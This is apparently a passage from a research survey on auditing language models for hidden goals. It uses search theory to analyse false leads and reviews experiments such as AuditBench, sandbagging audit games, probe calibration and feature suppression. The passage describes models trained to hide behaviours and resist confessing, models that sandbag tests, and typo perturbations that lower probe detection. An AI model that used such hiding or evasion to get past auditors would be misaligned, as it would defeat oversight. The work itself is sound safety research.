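| Ordinary long prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Hard negatives, single prompts | False alarms | 6.7% | 2.0% |
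| Hard negatives, conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as narratives | Misses | 42.5% | 69.6% |

Each choice of weights corresponds to a slope in the tangent rule, because minimising a weighted sum of the error rates on ordinary short prompts and short attacks picks the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals the ratio of the weights. That ratio is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. With the error rates in the table, the first choice would suit an auditor whose checks each take very roughly as much effort as 12 scans, and the second would suit one whose checks each take as much as about 70.

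For many audits, the false-alarm rate on hard negatives matters more than the rate on ordinary prompts. An auditor who scans features related to deception will mostly find fiction, fraud reports and similar material, which are hard negatives for a hidden goal. If a check takes as long as 100 scans, the average time per item is 1.7 scans at a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and 7.7 scans at 6.7%. A threshold chosen on ordinary prompts could therefore make the audit take more than four times as long as planned.

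The long prompts caused opposite failures in different probe designs. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used only its highest scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, presumably because a longer text offers more chances for a high score. The missed attacks would make an audit look clean, and the false alarms would give the auditor too many leads to check.

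Kramár and colleagues also tried using two thresholds. They relied on the probe alone for prompts that scored above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and used a language model to classify the roughly 8% in between. This gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. For an auditor, a low-effort second test like this reduces the average effort per check, which makes a lower initial threshold worthwhile.

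### Calibration on new data

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on one set of prompts may give far more on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. The linear probe's false-alarm rate rose to 12–20% on one collection of real prompts and 15–26% on another, depending on the model. The probe's harmless training examples had also included Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts tended to get unusually low scores.

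If a check takes as much effort as 100 scans, an auditor who planned for a 5% false-alarm rate and got 12% to 20% would need about 2 to 3.5 times the expected effort per item. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back close to 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it was 19–42%.

Even typing errors can lower a probe's detection rate. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to recognise malicious prompts from a Llama model's activations at the last token of the user's message. They made about three small changes to each test message, such as a neighbouring-key typo or a full stop in place of a question mark. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not restore the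 original performance, because the changes had moved malicious prompts in among the harmless ones.

Changing one character greatly alters the activations at that spot, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, retrained the probe to read the activations at the end of that text, and detected 98.65% of the malicious prompts that contained typos. Typos also had very little effect on probes that read the whole message, although their performance still dropped when every second word had a typo.

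Data from a new source caused much larger losses. When the researchers left one dataset out of training and tested the probe on it, the average detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 38.9%, even without typos and with the threshold reset for each dataset. At its default threshold, each of the five probe designs flagged more than 97% of one set of 2,500 harmless conversations about using software tools.

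These probes look for malicious prompts, but there is less evidence on how the false-alarm rates of deception probes carry over to new datasets. Many studies of deception probes report mainly AUCs, though *AgentDecept* reports detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, and *Telling FIBS* at 1%. Yoo and Skapars's role-playing probe had an AUC of 0.874 on a third new dataset, higher than on the two mentioned earlier. If its scores for honest and deceptive responses were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch only about 24% of deceptive responses there at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 6% and 3% on the other two. The real figures could be higher or lower, as the odd curve in *AgentDecept* shows.

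An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate on new data from the share of items flagged in a first batch, and reset the threshold before anyone checks the flagged items. But to measure sensitivity at the new threshold, the auditor would need model organisms that answer the same kinds of prompts.

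## How long to investigate a lead, and what confirms it

When a score passes the threshold, somebody has to investigate the lead and eventually stop. Identifying a contact as a wreck ends the investigation. But if the contact is only noise, there is nothing to identify, and a real submarine might also have gone unconfirmed for just as long. Leads in an audit differ in the same way. An auditor can drop a suspicious feature once it turns out to respond to crime novels. But if the auditor thinks a feature represents a hidden goal and fifty prompts have failed to bring the goal out, another prompt might still do so.

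### When to give up

In Iida and colleagues' model, a new contact has a known probability p of being the target. If it is the target, the investigation confirms it after a random time. If it is noise, no confirmation ever comes, so each hour without one makes the contact less likely to be real. A searcher who gives up on a real contact can still meet the target again later.

Let H(z) be the probability that the searcher confirms a real contact within z hours, and h(z) the slope of H. Let P(s) be the best achievable chance of success with s hours left. If the contact appears with t hours left, the searcher should stop at the z for which

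p h(z) / (1 − p H(z)) = P′(t − z) / (1 − P(t − z))

The left side is the chance per hour of confirming this contact, given that nothing has happened so far. The right side is the chance per hour of success from returning to broad search.

In their worked example, a contact appears every five units of time on average (a rate of 0.2), half of all contacts are real, and the time to confirm a real one is exponential with a mean of one unit. After z units of investigation without confirmation, the chance that the contact is real is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). This chance starts at 50% and falls to 27% after one unit, 12% after two and 7% after 2.6. In a long search, it is best to give up on a contact after 2.57 units without confirmation.

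A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. A searcher who always gives up after z units needs, on average,

1 + (10 + z) / (1 − e^(−z))

units to find the target. This is lowest at z = 2.61. The two answers differ slightly because 2.57 maximises the chance of success before a distant deadline, while 2.61 minimises the average time.

| Give up after | Average time to find the target | Real contacts abandoned |
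|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 61% |
| 1 | 18.4 | 37% |
| 2 | 14.9 | 14% |
| 2.6 | 14.6 | 7% |
| 4 | 15.3 | 2% |
| 10 | 21.0 | almost none |

Giving up too early is a worse mistake here than giving up too late. Giving up after one unit adds 26% to the average time, while giving up after four adds only 4%.

The rule changes near the deadline. If a contact appears with 3.85 units or fewer left, the searcher should investigate it until time runs out. With slightly more time left, the best stopping point drops abruptly from 3.85 to about 2.7 units. At exactly 3.85, stopping after 2.7 units and continuing to the deadline are equally good. After 2.7 units of silence, 1.15 units remain and the contact has a 6.3% chance of being real. Staying with it would confirm the target with probability 0.043. Returning to broad search would find the target with the same probability, which is low because a new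 contact would probably not appear in time.

For an audit, the supply of new leads matters more than the quality of the current one. If a new contact takes a units to find, the stopping time that minimises the average search satisfies

e^z = 1 + z + a/(1 − p)

and when p is small it has almost no effect. Suppose 2% of an auditor's leads are real, a real one takes two hours on average to confirm, and a scan supplies a new lead every 12 minutes. The auditor should then give up on each lead after about 50 minutes, although this confirms only a third of the real ones. The average time to find the target is about 151 hours. It would be 288 hours if the auditor spent 5.2 hours on each lead, which is the 2.6 units of the first example.

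This calculation assumes that an abandoned target will turn up again. An auditor should therefore record such a lead as unresolved, not false, and return to it later. The exponential distribution also implies that a confirmation can come at any moment. If a test takes a day to prepare, an auditor who stops after 50 minutes would never confirm anything.

Whether a weak lead is worth investigating depends on the other leads available. Iida and colleagues considered three classes of contact, with a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being real. When the classes were equally common, the long-run chance of success from broad search was about 0.08 per unit of time. The chance from investigating a 10% contact was initially 0.1, so it was worth investigating briefly. When 80% of contacts were in the 90% class, the chance from broad search rose to about 0.13, and it was better to ignore the 10% contacts until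 near the end.

### When the verdict can be wrong

The models so far assume that a confirmation is always correct. Komiya, Iida and Hohzaki (2006), in *An Optimal Investivation in Two Stage Search with Recognition Errors*, allowed for two kinds of mistake. The searcher may dismiss the real target, or may judge a false object to be real and lose time chasing it, which they called the penalty time. In their example, each mistake has a probability of 0.4, and a chase takes 60 time units on average, out of 160 for the whole search.

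They divided contacts into four classes, and half the contacts in each class were noise. In the weakest class, 10% were the target and 40% were false objects, so a verdict of "real" was wrong 73% of the time. In the best class, those two percentages were reversed, and the verdict was wrong 14% of the time. Under the best plan, searchers ignored the weakest class until late in the search, when little time remained to lose on a mistaken chase.

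The best plan also depended on what the false contacts were. Stopping early worked well when they were all noise, but when they were all real objects, it was better to investigate the more promising contacts until their identity was clear. Making every chase last exactly 60 units, instead of varying around that average, hardly changed the plan, so a rough estimate of the average may be enough.

The formula for the effective detection rate can include both mistakes. If the searcher dismisses the target with probability α, wrongly confirms a false contact with probability β, and loses x hours on each wrong confirmation, the rate becomes

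λ(1 − α) / (1 + φ(τ + βx))

In the earlier search with noise, λ was 0.05 per hour, φ was 0.5 per hour and τ was six hours, which gave a 0.71 chance of success in 100 hours. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and x = 30, the chance falls to 0.52. It rises to 0.58 if the searcher gives every contact judged real a second, five-hour test that catches four out of five wrong confirmations and never rejects the target. The second test can be fairly slow because few false contacts reach it.

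At the other extreme, *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* models a search with no investigation, which ends at the first "yes". If false contacts are ten times as common as contacts with the target, and verdicts are right 90% of the time for both kinds of contact, the first "yes" is right only 47% of the time, however long the search runs. An automatic monitor that shuts a model down at its first alarm is in much the same position, but an auditor can usually run another test.

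### How strong a confirmation has to be

In the example with a thousand features, a hit had a 1.8% chance of being the target. Raising this to 90% takes evidence that is about 500 times as likely if the hit is the target as if it is another feature. A test that confirms 90% of real targets must therefore confirm no more than about one false lead in 550.

One way to test a lead is to find out what the feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that does this by experiment. It proposes an explanation, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation where it failed. The agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best explanation has stopped changing and new prompts bring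 no new counterexamples.

One feature was originally labeled as representing knowledge and understanding of technology. After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responded to informal French in discussions of technical problems. An auditor could dismiss a lead after a similar finding and mark it as a searcher would mark a wreck.

A refined explanation ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. But each original had up to four refined versions. If all five explanations were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that refinement helps. The tests are still useful. They took about three minutes per feature, compared with seven seconds for a single-step label, so an auditor could test ten hits in half an hour.

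To learn what a feature does, the auditor needs to look at the model's behaviour as well as what activates the feature, starting with prompts where the suspected goal should show. Suppose a lead has a 50% chance of being real, and the goal would affect 5% of answers on the relevant topic. After 60 answers with no sign of the goal, the chance that the lead is real falls to about 4%. Deciding when to stop is the same problem as before, with prompts in place of hours. The calculation fails if the prompts lack whatever triggers the behaviour, because even 600 ordinary answers would then be no evidence against the lead.

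### Suppressing a feature

If the behaviour does appear, the auditor can suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour stops. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, did this with planted goals. They trained a shared set of features on four language models, described a fifth model as far as possible in terms of those features, and then trained an SAE on the remainder. A goal unique to the fifth model should show up in the remainder, but a goal shared by all five would not.

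The researchers gave versions of Mistral and Qwen one of three objectives each: to promote an invented dessert brand, to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, or to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, by comparison, the first relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, so an auditor working down either list would have had to check several false leads first.

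Wu and Che then combined the top six features into one direction and suppressed it while the model wrote its answers. The share of answers showing the objective, averaged over the objectives and both models, fell from 1.000 to 0.000. The fall was sudden, with the share still at 0.588 at a strength of 14 but down to 0.050 at 15 and zero at 16. Suppressing the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

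The share stayed at zero on the control prompts, but it was already zero before the intervention and could not have fallen. The controls therefore can't rule out that the intervention simply disrupted the model, and Wu and Che acknowledge that it can make answers generic. Better controls would be a random direction of the same size and a different behaviour that the model already shows. In a separate test on Qwen's political answers, suppression reduced refusals from 100% to 64% and left 100 answers on subjects such as mathematics and cooking essentially unchanged. This is better evidence that the effect was specific, but nobody had planted anything in that case, so the right answer is unknown.

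Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, showed how much the random control matters. They trained three models on invented medical notes, then looked for features that would stop the models from revealing the patients' names, numbers and email addresses. Suppressing a feature usually counts as a success if it makes the memorised detail less probable, and by that measure 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail succeeded. Lee and colleagues then required the feature to have at least five times the effect of a random direction of the same size, on both that measure and a second one. Only one combination passed, and lowering the threshold to twice the effect raised the total to three.

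In one layer of Gemma, random directions suppressed patients' names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs. In a layer of Llama, the chosen feature for names beat random directions, but 14 of 20 other features from the same SAE had a larger effect. An auditor should therefore use other features as controls too. For the one combination that passed, the effect was about 2,000 times that of a random direction, and the model's scores on three general tests changed by at most one point. Two features that failed lowered their models' scores by 12 to 34 points.

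If the other 35 combinations count as false leads, the usual measure wrongly confirmed 16 of them, or 46%. At that rate, passing it could raise a lead's chance of being real from 1.8% to only about 4%. The measure probably does better on an arbitrary feature, because Lee and colleagues picked each feature for doing well on it in earlier data.

Steering has a similar weakness. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that language models adopt, steered models with SAE features and with random directions. Between 74% and 79% of the features had a consistent effect, depending on the layer, but so did 15% to 31% of the random directions. Features were thus only two to five times as likely as random directions to have a consistent effect. A consistent effect also doesn't distinguish a hidden goal from a false target, since steering with a feature for crime fiction should have one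 too.

### When patching creates the effect

In activation patching, researchers often copy only one direction of the activations, which they train to produce the change they want. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching that direction can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

They illustrated it with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is zero for every input, so the third normally carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.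 The patch produces exactly the output for input 5 without changing the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical sentence from the task, two people go to a store, one of them hands over some milk, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. Patching a trained direction in one layer component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not reach the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They argued that the original effect should have largely survived if it had come from the model's normal pathway.

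In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that cannot reach the output left only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the patches in that component changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. They believed a well-supported case would reveal something real about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a small shift can matter, because several components often contribute to one answer.

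*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, or it can activate hidden pathways that falsely confirm a hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a measure of how unusual the activations are responds to both cases, so an auditor cannot tell them apart with that measure alone.

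Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more practical check, comparing the trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces there. To a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one example, a trained direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

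They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects and treating any excess as a product of the training. If the direction has an effect but the whole state has none, the result is not evidence that the network uses that place. A state may have an effect only in combination with others, so they also patch it together with a second part of the same layer.

This check would flag the 46.7% result in GPT-2. It would also show a modest excess for a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, which had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does. It also can't settle whether a dormant pathway is an illusion or a discovery. That question is narrower for an auditor, because a pathway that only the patch activates can't explain what the model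 does in ordinary use.

A causal test can also make a real lead look false. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers disable one component, a normally inactive backup can take over, so the behaviour continues even though the disabled component had been causing it. An auditor who suppresses a feature and sees no change should therefore suppress related features together before dismissing any of them.

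## What false leads have cost in auditing experiments

The search models predict how false leads slow an audit, but most of the rates in the examples so far were invented. Several recent experiments provide real figures. The researchers either planted a behaviour in a language model or measured the cause of a behaviour, so they could tell afterwards which leads were true.

### The AuditBench trials

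The most detailed evidence comes from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, two using conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and two using 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every copy not to confess. One copy in each pair saw only conversations edited so that it revealed nothing. The other also saw its original confessions as examples to avoid, which made it better at hiding the behaviour.

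The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 extra tools, for a total of over 11,000 runs. Each run had a limit of 25,000 tokens, excluding text returned by the tools.

| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
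| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, with no chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results.

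### False confessions

With honesty steering, each question to the target produced an ordinary answer and a steered one. The researchers computed the steering vector from the difference between an honest reply and a deceptive one. The steered answers often included confessions to misalignment that the target did not have. When the two answers differed, the agent investigated the confession instead of exploring elsewhere. The success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

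These false contacts came from the intervention, and the agent could not avoid them because the steering tool replaced the ordinary chat tool. But the format alone probably doesn't explain the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a vector computed from prompts that push a model to confess, using the same two-answer format. It was one of the two strongest tools that use the target's internals, and it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

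If we treat each run as a random search, success rates of 35.5% with chat alone and 22.3% with steering correspond to averages of roughly 0.44 and 0.25 finds per run, so steering cut the effective detection rate by about 42%. If false leads caused the whole loss by taking up time, the agent used about 0.74 tokens on them for every token of other work. With steering, it would have needed about 43,000 tokens to match its success rate with chat alone.

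This treats all 56 models as equally hard to audit, which they were not. The agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others hardly ever, and a moderate loss of time makes little difference to how often it finds either kind. So either the agent lost more time than this, or the false confessions did harm beyond taking up time.

The way the researchers tuned the tool may have contributed. They tried several strengths of steering and measured how often the answers gave evidence of the true behaviour. Stronger steering gave more evidence but less coherent answers, so they chose a compromise. They do not report counting answers that pointed to a wrong behaviour, so in effect they set the tool's threshold using its sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate.

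### Leads from Petri

Petri is an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations with a model, which another model then scores. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it about 318 times on each target, using 106 standard scenarios, and kept the 50 conversations that scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigating agent could read a summary of each one, so it had 50 contacts from a broad search that Petri had already done.

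Overall success fell only from 35.5% to 30.9%, but success on individual behaviours changed substantially in both directions. When the planted behaviour was deferring to users even when they were wrong, the agent found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. When it was withholding information from users who might harm animals, the agent found it in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone.

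Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as that the target was trying to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, but most of the planted behaviours were milder habits such as flattery, so the leads came mainly from scenarios poorly suited to revealing those habits.

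The harm done by a ready-made list of leads can be easy to miss. Petri's conversations and the text of its summaries did not count towards the agent's budget, so the harm shows up only in the questions that the agent no longer asked. An agent that explored by itself before reading the summaries might have found more of both behaviours, but the experiment did not test this.

### Where looking inside helped

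Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use the target's internals. Besides the two kinds of steering and the SAE, they tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and the logit lens, which shows what words a middle layer's activations would predict.

On models with the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat alone on the document-trained models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the five tools lowered success by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. For the hardest type, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than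 chat alone, and none added more than 2.1 points.

SAEs raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which don't use the model's internals, raised it to 15. Across all the behaviours, however, SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit.

One target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that looks inside the model helped the agent find this. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's messages, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

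### Why good evidence did not always help

Several tools produced accurate evidence about a planted behaviour without improving the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons, and the false-contact model fully covers only one.

Agents often failed to make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never called it. When they used prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. These are failures to search broadly and have nothing to do with false contacts. Scaffolding fixed much of the problem by running the searches itself, and it raised success with text completion by about 23 points. That gain is larger than the drop caused by honesty steering, so unused tools may have held these audits back more than false leads did.

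Noisy tools also distracted agents from more productive work. The researchers' examples are honesty steering and Petri, and here the false-contact model applies directly.

In other cases the agent had true evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

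The search model of Komiya and colleagues partly covers such mistakes, since it allows the searcher to dismiss the real target. But their searcher knows what the target is. The agent had to find the target and also work out what it was, a step that none of the search models described earlier includes.

### Ten free guesses

The agent needs only one of its ten guesses to be right. It is told that a planted behaviour definitely exists, and encouraged to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many and to keep those it is less sure of. If it always submitted ten and at most one in each set was right, no more than 3.6% of its guesses were correct with chat alone.

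The scoring can reward guessing. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without asking the target anything, and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool. The real agent did not have the list, but the example shows that a success rate is weak evidence of how many wrong guesses an agent made. Scaffolded text completion, for instance, might have reached 58.0% with either two or nine wrong guesses per run.

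Under these rules, a false lead can do harm only by using up effort or taking one of the ten places. In a real audit, a wrong accusation could also delay a release or lead developers to retrain a sound model. Honesty steering would probably look even worse if wrong guesses counted against the agent.

All 56 targets had a planted behaviour, so the results cannot show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Some wrong guesses may also not be false leads, because Llama may have had unusual behaviours before the researchers trained it.

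A later check came closer to counting false leads. A language model scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours that nobody had meant to plant. Only one could be reproduced, which was that the target sometimes finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

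The researchers also tried to reproduce the other behaviours the scan had flagged, using about 17,000 new responses, and saw them less than 1% of the time. They suspect these behaviours were rare accidents of sampling. If so, the leads were noise contacts, and the check found nothing to mark. The researchers do not report how many such leads there were, so the number of responses used to check each one is unknown.

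### Games with innocent models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which human teams investigated a single model with a hidden objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. That game had no innocent models designed to attract suspicion. Taylor, Black and colleagues included such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. In each game, one team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that were benign, and the other team had to decide which were sandbagging. In the final game, the first team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

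| Stage | Person-hours | Sandbaggers caught | Benign models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game with simpler models | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training the models | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training allowed | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

After 160 hours, the auditing team rated all three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. The only model it was confident about deploying, Cedar, was a sandbagger. One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the team already had for comparison and knew to be harmless. The other team had only added layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they took its ordinary failures as deliberate and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

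In the last stage, the auditors could train a model on one correct answer to a test and see whether its score jumped. This exposed Cedar and lowered their suspicion of a benign model called Maple. But they ran out of time before training Yew at all, or training the other sandbagger, Oak, on the one test where it was hiding its ability. As a result, they didn't withdraw a false accusation against Yew, and they dropped a correct lead on Oak. Later analysis suggests that the two missed checks would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak.

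The stated probabilities may be exaggerated. To win, the auditors had to rate sandbaggers at 90% or more and benign models at 50% or less, and in the last stage they rated both Oak and Maple at 49%. There are also too few verdicts to give a reliable rate. Even if the verdicts were independent, three accusations out of three would be compatible, at the 5% level, with a true rate as low as 37%, and none out of three with a rate as high as 63%. To show that a team accuses fewer than one benign model in ten, researchers would need at least 29 benign models with no accusations.

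### Counting wrong answers

False leads can also come from asking a model about itself. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) compared two adapters, small additions to a network that train it to describe what it has learned. They collected 500 answers with each adapter from each of eight versions of the model Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without.

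An existing adapter named a distinctive but wrong behaviour in 59% of its answers. A new adapter did so in 29%, but it needs the data used to train the audited model. Based on human checks of the automatic scoring, the old adapter's rate was 1.3 to 1.7 times the new one's, a smaller gap than in the raw figures. For two versions of the audited model, at least 99% of the old adapter's answers named a wrong behaviour, so asking more questions would only have produced more false leads. Most of its wrong answers about the version with no hidden behaviour were also invented quirks. These figures are a good measure of how often the adapters produced false leads, but nobody investigated the leads, so there is no data on how long checking them takes.

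In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false explanation misleads an auditor. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a false explanation based on the wrong facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

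Truthful explanations raised the agent's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. False ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, though this small drop may be partly chance. False explanations also led the agent to name the wrong facts more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 15.2% expected by chance. If these averages are right, reading explanations improves accuracy on average as long as more than about 18% of them are truthful. The harm was probably small because the agent could easily check each explanation against ten real decisions. The agents in AuditBench had no such easy check for a false confession.

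Methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the car-buying models. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For the best method, the figures were 3% and 56%. A high logit lens score was therefore mostly a false target, a sign that the model represented the fact but not that the model used it.

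### Clues about natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that models show without special training. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

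The researchers then asked another agent to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 scored an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With an activation oracle, an SAE or the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to translate activations into text, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the translation tool.

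The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the translation tool, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it did not. In one earlier run, Gemma filled in a streaming channel's name, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. The translated activations described famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had come up with the name itself. Gemma had actually copied it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt.

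The translated text contained at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so a clue was about 1.6 times as likely for a true claim. In the example with a thousand features, evidence of that strength would raise a hit's chance of being real from 1.8% to 2.8%. The clues were weaker evidence than that, because most repeated what the agent could already see in the conversation.

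This experiment deliberately did not let the agent run the edit to check its leads, though a real auditor often could. It does give a price for such checks. A thorough investigation of one behaviour, with roughly 10 to 15 edits, cost about $1 in charges for the investigating model, or $1.90 with the screening beforehand and the verification afterwards. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study.

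Karvonen and colleagues also disagree with Sheshadri and colleagues about which part of an investigation is hard. Sheshadri and colleagues think the right hypothesis is hard to find but easy to verify with evidence. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to include roughly the right explanation among its first 10 to 100 guesses for almost any unexpected behaviour, so they think the hard part is telling which guess is right. They gave language models only a description of the behaviour in each of four published cases where the translation tool had revealed a cause. The models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

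Both may be right about their own tasks. Karvonen and colleagues start from a behaviour someone has already noticed, whereas the agent in AuditBench first had to find one. Once an auditor has seen the behaviour, a list of 100 guesses with one correct answer contains 99 false leads, and the effort needed to search it depends almost entirely on how much effort each check takes.

### The missing measurements

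None of these experiments recorded everything needed to estimate how much false leads slow an audit.

| Experiment | Targets with nothing to find | Wrong answers counted | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None | No | Total tokens only |
| Taylor and colleagues | Three per game | Yes | Total hours only |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | One | Yes | No checks made |
| Zhong and colleagues | None | Yes | Not recorded |
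| Karvonen and colleagues | About half the claims were false | Yes | Average price of an investigation |

Wu and Che reported the ranks of their planted features, but those ranks do not show how long it took to dismiss a higher-ranked candidate.

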